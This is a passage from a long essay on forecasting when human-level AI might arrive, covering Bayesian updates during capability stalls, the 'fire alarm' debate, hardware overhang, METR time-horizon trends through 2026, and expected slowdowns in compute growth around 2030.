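The products add up to 44.2%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Before the stall, the step model contributed 25% × 1/9, or 2.8 percentage points, to the chance that AI arrives in the next year. Afterwards it contributes 38% × 1/6, or 6.3 points. The chance of a very long wait has also more than doubled, because the probability of a dead end has risen from 25% to 57%. Steady progress toward a predictable date has lost most of its probability.

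The total chance for the next year can still fall, because the linear model also contributes to it. If the linear model gave a next-year chance above about 8% both before and after the stall, its loss of credibility outweighs the step model's gain.

Changing the assumptions shows where these results come from:

| Assumption changed | Linear after | Step after | Dead end after | Step model's contribution to next year |
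|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 38% | 57% | 2.8% → 6.3% |
| 20% chance that tests would miss steady progress | 22% | 31% | 47% | 2.8% → 5.2% |
| Step model starts at 5%, dead end at 45% | 5% | 7% | 89% | 0.6% → 1.1% |
| Step model starts at 45%, dead end at 5% | 7% | 80% | 13% | 5.0% → 13.3% |
| Threshold could be as high as 10⁴² FLOP | 5% | 42% | 53% | 1.7% → 3.5% |

The step model's contribution rises in every row for the same reason. Under an even spread, the threshold was initially as likely to lie in the fourth year's order of magnitude as in the first year's. After three years without success, the forecaster rules out every possibility inconsistent with the stall and scales up the rest. If the stall had a 44% chance, the contribution grows by a factor of 1/0.44, or 2.3. The rise therefore depends on how surprising the stall was, and most of that surprise comes from the linear model.

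A stall never favours the step model over a dead end. The two start out equally likely in the first row and end at odds of 2 to 3, because flat years are certain under a dead end but not under the step model. The gap widens as the stall gets longer. Even so, the probability that the step model contributes to the next year keeps rising. After six flat years the model has a 25% chance of being right and contributes 8%, and after eight it has a 10% chance and contributes 10%. Its contribution falls to zero after the ninth year.

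The forecast therefore depends heavily on how plausible a dead end was to begin with, which people who follow AI closely disagree about. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that AI researchers have only a few. Tsvi considers the performance of present systems weak evidence that they contain the rest, because they need far more data than people do and perform poorly on truly novel tasks. If this is right, even a long run of good results before a stall would do little to rule out a dead end. The new mathematical proofs that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 weaken the point about novelty, but the point about data still holds.

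Abram, Tsvi's opponent in the same debate, relies on the companies' record of changing their methods. A model that only imitates text can't be expected to do much better than the people who wrote it. In 2022 companies began training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, because people can judge an answer more easily than they can write a good one. In 2024 they began training models to reason on problems with checkable solutions, so those problems no longer needed human judges. Abram also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which suggests that the amount of data models need is not fixed. Researchers who hit an obstacle can also keep trying until something works.

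If Abram is right, a method can reach a dead end even if the field hasn't. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a replacement that leads straight to human-level AI. In the first row of the table, this possibility adds 1.3 percentage points to the chance of human-level AI in the next year before the stall, and 2.8 after it. So even a forecaster who decides the current method is probably a dead end shouldn't treat the next few years as safe.

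### Is there a fire alarm?

These calculations assume that a forecaster can learn something from what is visible. Yudkowsky argued that people outside the leading project can learn very little about timing, because the last years before a breakthrough look much like the decades before it.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) takes its title from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to seem calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. A fire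 alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expected no equivalent of a fire alarm for AI. Any sign short of human-level AI itself would be open to dispute, as smoke is. When a computer first does something impressive, people learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than they thought. Chess had once seemed to require general intelligence, but Deep Blue's win mostly showed that a program could play chess without it. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other proposed milestones that AI has since passed, including Go, the Turing test, making art and driving. None persuaded people in general that human-level AI was imminent.

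The historical part of the argument concerns experts who were wrong shortly before a breakthrough:

| Expert | What he said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | People would not fly for fifty years | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
| Ernest Rutherford, 1933 | Useful energy from atoms was "moonshine" | A working reactor in 1942 |
| Enrico Fermi, 1939 | 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible | He oversaw the first one in 1942 |

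Most people learned that nuclear weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky thinks it is natural to misjudge how close a technology is. When experts say that something is fifty years away, they often mean that they can't see how to do it with their present tools, and they can feel that way even two years before it happens. Progress also depends on the people who know the most, so everyone else will see more missing pieces than the leaders do. Tools also improve, and Yudkowsky estimates that in 2017 a computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely manage with neural networks five years earlier.

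He also doubted that experts who called AI distant had worked out a forecast. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense. The best score on the schemas was then 50 to 60%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, which did not refute the prediction but made it look less safe.

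In terms of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky claims that experts' scepticism is about as likely when AI is near as when it is far. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI is two years away, and thinks leading researchers would publicly call it distant 80% of the time if it were two years away and 90% of the time if it were not. Hearing them call it distant would lower the forecaster's estimate only from 10% to 9%.

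Aird (2020) points out in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that the historical cases are less clear than they look. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, said he meant 10%. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech and may reflect a moment of frustration or be a good story. Rutherford's dismissal so annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard that it helped prompt him to think of the chain reaction. The bomb surprised the public partly because governments built it in secret during a war.

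Aird's more important objection is that people chose these cases because the predictions failed. Someone could find four bad expert predictions whether experts were usually right or usually wrong, so the examples are little evidence of how often such predictions fail. Commenters on the essay defended Yudkowsky. One pointed out that listeners who hear "remote" can't know that the speaker means 10%, and that even Fermi, a few years before the reactor, lacked most of the information he needed to predict it. That supports a modest version of the argument, that confident dismissals are weak evidence, but not the claim that nobody can forecast a technology more than a year or two ahead. The missile case shows that people who track the right quantity can sometimes predict a jump.

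Grace (2021) questions the comparison itself, pointing out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks societies usually come to take a danger seriously without any single signal, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk looking foolish. She agrees that embarrassment probably slows this down, but suggests correcting for the bias instead of waiting for an alarm or giving up on evidence.

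Events since 2017 support parts of both accounts. As Yudkowsky expected, no single achievement has settled the matter, and experts still disagree by decades. But forecasters have changed their minds in response to ordinary evidence. Within two years, Cotra moved her median date about ten years earlier, without waiting for an alarm. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an idea that a small group develops out of public view, as in Byrnes's scenario. In that case, a stall in public AI systems would be almost no evidence of how close the other approach was.

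### Hardware overhang

If a missing idea causes the stall, computers keep improving while researchers look for it. This builds up a hardware overhang, which can make the eventual jump larger. With training compute growing fivefold a year, researchers would have 125 times as much of it after a three-year stall and about ten million times as much after a ten-year stall.

The jump can be large even if ability rises fairly gently with computing power. Suppose a new method follows the step model's formula with a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP and a k of 0.5. If researchers discover it when they can afford a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, its ability starts at 24%. If they discover it three years later, with 125 times as much training compute, it starts at 78%, and people never see the weaker versions.

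An overhang also affects how many copies of a system can run. If Grok 4's training took 100 days, its computers averaged about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, they could run nearly 60,000 brain-scale systems at once. After three more years of fivefold annual growth, the same share of the industry's hardware could run about 7 million. A long stall followed by a breakthrough could therefore leave much less time to adapt than steady progress to the same point.

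The argument works only if the idea could have come at any time, whatever computers researchers had. Moravec replied to McCarthy that researchers find ideas by running experiments, which faster machines make possible. If so, researchers should find the new method soon after computers are fast enough to test it, before a large overhang builds up. New methods also tend to start out crude and need adjustment at each larger size, which spreads their gains over time.

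AI's history has no clear example of a large overhang. When the freeze at 1 MIPS ended and researchers began using faster machines, progress was gradual. Reasoning models are a closer example, because DeepSeek made large gains on long sums with a network it already had. But on Epoch AI's index, that change appears as a modest jump followed by faster growth, far short of a leap to human level.

The size of an overhang also depends on whether companies keep buying computers when their products stop improving. If investors lose patience, an ability stall can turn into an input stall, and the overhang stops growing.

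### When does a step model become unfalsifiable?

A step model predicts little visible improvement before the threshold, so its supporters can treat every flat year as expected. This is reasonable only if they have said where the threshold might be. If the forecaster with nine orders of magnitude left raises the upper limit by one more after every failed year, nine will always remain. The hazard rate then stays at 1/9, the forecaster always expects AI in 4.5 years, and no stall, however long, can count against the model.

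The complaint is common in arguments about AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar charge against people who think AI will destroy the world, and objects that they have no standard argument for critics to answer. A reader replied that it is unfair to insist on empirical evidence alone. That reply is partly right about step models too, because a good theory can justify expecting a threshold before anyone crosses it. Physicists had strong grounds to expect that uranium had a critical mass, but they could measure the quantities that determined it. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

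A forecaster can reasonably raise the limit because of new evidence, such as a discovery that the brain does more computation than Carlsmith estimated. A forecaster who raises it only because AI has not arrived should first take probability away from the thresholds that have failed, as Cotra's rule requires, and give some of it to the dead end.

Passing the whole range without success would refute a step model with a fixed limit, but that could take decades. The steepness of the step can be tested sooner. If k is 2, ability stays close to zero until effective compute nears the threshold, so a long period of useful, steadily improving systems below the threshold is strong evidence against the model. Under this model, GPT-5's score of 57% on the AGI test would mean it had just passed the threshold, and a further tenfold increase in effective compute should have raised the score above 99%. At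 the growth rate Crox reported, that increase took about a year. Claude Fable 5.2, released 15 months after GPT-5, scores only about 87% on the rough conversion from Epoch AI's index, which is close to the maximum for a model without long-term memory. This is evidence against a sharp step in overall ability, though a step in memory alone remains possible.

During a stall, finer measurements can distinguish the step model from a dead end, which flat scores alone can't do. Suppose AI agents complete no more long jobs than they did three years ago, but their error rate at each step of a job has kept falling. Assume a falling error rate has an 80% chance under the step model, 10% under a dead end and 90% under the linear model, where the tests would have missed the steady progress. Starting from the probabilities after three flat years, the probability of the step model rises from 38% to 74%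 and that of a dead end falls from 57% to 14%. If the error rate has stopped falling too, the probability of the step model drops to 13% and that of a dead end rises to 86%.

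## Were the stalls reported since 2024 real?

Since late 2024, people have claimed three times that AI progress had stalled or was about to, and enough time has passed to check each claim. In November 2024, the claim was that larger training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. In August 2025, it was that GPT-5 was a small improvement. In February 2026, three researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the best-known measure of progress and projected a plateau.

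### Larger training runs, late 2024

The technology news site The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. He thought researchers now had to find something else to scale up. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued for years that scaling alone would not lead to human-level AI, took the reports as confirmation.

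OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its gains fitted the scaling laws, but the company later withdrew it. The linear model predicts both, since under it each equal gain in ability costs ten times as much as the last. A company can therefore find that bigger runs are no longer worth the money while ability stays exactly on trend.

Models without reasoning also kept improving. On Epoch AI's index, nearly all their gains between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 came after February 2024. At most, then, there was an ability stall in one method, and its replacement was already public. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports appeared. A forecaster who mistook slower returns from pretraining for slower progress in AI would not have expected today's best index score until 2031.

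### How METR measures a time horizon

The other two episodes depend on time horizons, so it helps to know how METR gets them. It starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to attempt them. A task's difficulty is the average time that successful people took. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the points where that curve crosses 50% and 80%. The curve has the form:

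chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Together they imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 completes 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones.

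In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists limits that METR acknowledges in its tasks, including that a computer must be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Witkin also thinks METR recruited too few people to time the tasks and drew them from its own circle. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

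These are good reasons not to read a horizon as the length of job an employer could give an AI. They matter less to whether progress has stopped, because that depends on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. This would make those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true pace could differ from the estimate.

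### GPT-5, August 2025

Many people had expected GPT-5 to be as big a leap as GPT-4 had been. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released a month before, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April.

Some readers of tdo's post drew conclusions about timing by comparing actual progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario published that spring in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its fastest curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. One commenter could not see any company multiplying GPT-5's 25 minutes by eight in the time left, and called the result strong evidence against that curve. Another pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 75%, while the scenario had it reaching 85% by the end of the month.

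GPT-5 was in line with the long-run trend. It came 113 days after o3 with a horizon 49% longer, a rate of one doubling every 197 days. METR (2026) puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. Progress since 2024 had been faster, at about four months per doubling, so people used to that pace saw a slowdown. OpenAI had also released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so people compared GPT-5 with a model four months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with its predecessors from before ChatGPT.

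GPT-5 did not test whether larger training runs still bring progress, because OpenAI had moved its effort into post-training and used a smaller run. That could have been mistaken for a stall in inputs, but the industry's computing power was still growing.

The sceptical commenters were barely right about 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows METR's 80% time horizon reaching four hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, a few months behind the curve that had looked refuted.

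### The S-curve paper, February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had found that exponential growth fitted these horizons well. An S-shaped curve starts out exponential, becomes roughly straight and then flattens. The inflection point of the fitted curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this reading the slowdown had already begun.

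They also offered an explanation, in which two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

In this model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve. Base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. When several S-curves follow one another and multiply, the product provably keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. A trend can therefore look smooth for years while depending on a new invention arriving each time an old one runs out. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

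The statistical case for the S-curve was weak. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so that a doubling from one minute to two counted as much as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, that their main model has more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

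The single S-curve implied a ceiling of between three and four hours, because such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, and the best models of June 2025 had horizons of between an hour and a half and two hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month as the paper, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its horizon as 12 hours. METR had revised its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's figure to about three hours, but a change of that size is too small to reconcile the 12-hour horizon with the ceiling.

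The two-part model lasted longer because it predicted no plateau before the summer, but it failed in the autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

| Date | Model | 50% horizon | Tasks |
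|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | Original |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | Original |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | Revised |
| Early 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | Revised |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | New, harder |

The rows do not form one consistent series. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and an increase from there to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, longer than the 3.6 months METR reports. Harder tasks may explain the difference.

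Only the paper's explanation still holds. If progress depends on a supply of new methods, a long smooth trend does not guarantee that the next method will arrive. Ge and colleagues left open how likely another breakthrough as large as reasoning is, and their equations cannot be used to estimate it.

### Tests that wore out and models nobody saw

Of everything recorded since 2024, the saturation of METR's own tasks looks most like a stall. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its newly enlarged task set as already nearly saturated. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. If it completes almost all of them, the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest task. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. After Claude Mythos Preview, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the graph had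 broken.

Marcus replied that plenty of room remained at 80 or 95% success. He was right, and the point is useful because a forecaster can switch to the stricter standard when the looser one no longer measures progress. If METR had neither switched standards nor added longer tasks, its chart would have flattened during 2026 while models kept improving. Only the measurement would have stalled, but someone who saw only the chart could have mistaken this for the plateau Ge and colleagues had projected.

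Companies also leave some of their best models unreleased. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that scores on the company's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models had finished training between July and October 2026. Public models alone gave weaker evidence of a speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone who saw only public models could describe the year as one jump, at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it.

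METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much".

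Forecasters have moved their dates a good deal in response. Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Within weeks she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that those for software engineering were far too conservative. After the Anthropic report, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the intelligence explosion would be happening in 2027 "after all". Part of the change came from forecasters learning things that had already been true for months, which is a risk of forecasting from public releases.

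### Paid projects and open-ended work

Companies can most easily train AI on tasks that a computer can score, so progress on those tasks might be weak evidence of progress on other work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, is a partial check. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

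The same table gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch AI's index, that model is eight points behind Claude Fable 5.2, or about seven months at the recent pace, and Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many acceptable projects. These results show no sign of a stall. But freelance projects are easier to judge than much of what salaried people do, because each comes with a brief and ends in a finished product.

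In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff had faced in their jobs. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

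METR's November update included similar tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff graded new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects.

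The chasm itself is well supported. That it is growing is harder to show, because Hong's test and METR's evaluation-design task have each produced one round of results, and one round gives a level without a pace. METR did find models improving on tasks that are hard to score. The best series on real work comes from inside OpenAI, whose staff estimated how often agents finished research tasks on their own. These are the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*:

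| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle at the March success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Success varied widely by type of job. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

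Naam reads the same company's data much less favourably, because he requires 80% success. By that standard, he estimates the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests.

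The two readings are compatible. Agents are rapidly getting better at finishing long jobs some of the time, and more slowly getting better at finishing short ones nearly always. The first improvement helps employers who can easily check the results, but the rest have to wait for the second. If reliability on messy work levelled off while benchmark scores kept climbing, that would be a real stall in ability, and METR's chart would not show it.

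### What this much progress implies

This record is incompatible with a pure step model. Between GPT-3.5 and the best models of November 2026, horizons grew about 3,200-fold, or nearly twelve doublings in under five years, and people found uses for the models throughout. A supporter can reply, as Byrnes does, that the decisive threshold is still ahead, but must then limit the claim that little is visible beforehand to the new method itself.

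A supporter could also say that the step is happening now, and the Remote Labor Index makes this somewhat plausible. If effective compute kept growing at the 10.7-fold a year that Crox reported, the index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% implies a k of about 1.3 in the step model's formula. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes about one and a half orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is much closer to a step than the six implied by the AGI scores. Some of that steepness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. The claim is easy to test, since the index passes 90% around September 2027 on that curve and in about March 2028 on a straight line through the two scores.

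The linear model predicted the shape of progress better than its speed. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Growth did not slow during any of the three reported stalls, but it did speed up overall. In March 2025, a forecaster who assumed a one-hour horizon and METR's seven-month doubling time would have expected a 27-hour horizon in December 2027, about a year later than it was reached.

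That March, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over two and a half doublings from 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the best models would reach a month around September 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, they would reach it around the middle of 2028. Both dates are for completing half of the tasks, and only cover software tasks with answers that a computer can check. No one yet has a series long enough to extrapolate for work at 80% reliability inside a real company, where Naam's figures start from minutes.

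## What would slower growth in computing power mean for timing?

Forecasts that AI will handle month-long tasks by 2027 or 2028 assume that the inputs to AI keep growing. Several writers expect growth in computing power to slow sharply around 2030, as spending, chip production and electricity reach their limits. They think human-level AI will probably arrive by about then, and that if it doesn't, its chance of arriving in any given year will fall.

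### "This decade or bust"

Since 2020, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold a year. Companies made up the difference by spending more and training for longer. Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI since 2014, argued in early 2025 that they could not keep this up for many more years. He thought the largest technology companies could afford a $10 billion training run in 2028, but the next tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the one after that trillions. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many chips would need at least 40%. Todd expected growth in both computing power and research staff to slow between 2028 and 2032. He gave roughly even odds that AI would have transformative effects by around 2030, though his estimate varied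 between 30% and 80% from day to day.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) summed up the argument as "this decade or bust", where "bust" means a lower chance of AGI each year. After 2030, he wrote, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements. If AGI doesn't arrive this decade, he thinks the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

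In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who analyses AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much growth in computing power would slow. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and he expected one to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, the price would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending levels off, the computing power of these systems grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which is 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

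One reader thought chipmakers' profit margins would shrink and their factories would keep expanding, which would leave growth at about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader expected that if growth in computing power slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies would keep finding better ways to use the computers they already had.

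### Investment, chips and power in 2026

Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Customers are also paying for more of this spending, with Anthropic's annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This revenue growth weakens the part of the argument that depends on investors losing patience.

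The physical limits look more serious, because the leading companies' computing power is growing faster than the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing at the same rate. At the end of 2025, the two companies were using 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. If their use keeps growing fourfold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, they will need all of it between spring 2029 and the start of 2030.

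After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require worldwide investment to more than double every year. Investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is dramatically speeding up the economy by then. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly, since even flat spending would add chips for years.

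Forecast growth in data-centre power suggests a similar date. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that the world will add 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. The yearly additions would therefore grow by 67% in 2027 but by at most 43% in 2029. Computing power will grow faster than these figures suggest, because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. But adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost about $5 trillion at current prices, and more once companies start building the power plants for later years.

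Chip factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects only about 100 of the most advanced machines a year by 2030. He says suppliers at the far end of the chain take years to respond to demand, though his host found it hard to believe that a shortage of mirrors could hold back an industry worth trillions. Memory chips are also in short supply, and their makers have raised prices quickly. A gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems takes about 170,000 wafers of memory chips, nearly three times the number needed for processors.

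Building data centers is a smaller problem, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer and that investors will want to see returns on one before paying for the next. Training runs also can't get much longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027.

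A slowdown around the end of the decade therefore looks likely, though it will probably be gentler than Nesov first described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges growth at current rates technically feasible until about 2030 and says experts disagree about what happens after that. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov now expects the largest training runs to grow from about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, or 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply would allow runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030, a range that includes Nesov's figure for 2031.

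### A slowdown before the threshold

The forecaster in the earlier example thinks the threshold for human-level AI is equally likely to lie in any of the next nine orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years without reaching the threshold, and then by only 0.3 a year. Five orders of magnitude are left, so the hazard rate is:

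0.3 / 5 = 6%

Without the slowdown it would have been 1/5, or 20%. The median further wait is the time needed to cover half of what is left. That is now 2.5 / 0.3, or about 8 years, instead of 2.5 years.

Growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year means that effective compute doubles annually. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on algorithms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, divide the recent growth, roughly tenfold a year, into 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from more investment and threefold from better algorithms. Different parts of this could stop:

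| After the fourth year | Growth in effective compute | Chance in the next year | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 10-fold a year | 20% | 2.5 years |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5-fold | 13% | 4 years |
| Algorithms also slow, to 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 6% | 8 years |
| Algorithms stop improving | 1.5-fold | 4% | 14 years |

The hazard rate still rises after the slowdown, as it does in any search through a limited range, but with computing power growing by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the rate takes nearly 12 years to return to 20%.

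At the start of the example, AI has a 44% chance of arriving before the slowdown. The slowdown delays the median arrival date by only about a year, from 4.5 years away to 5.7. But the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure AI will have arrived moves from 8 years away to almost 18. Todd and Dwarkesh Patel describe this pattern. Two forecasters can therefore agree closely on the median date but differ by a decade on the 90% date.

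### The same slowdown under the other models

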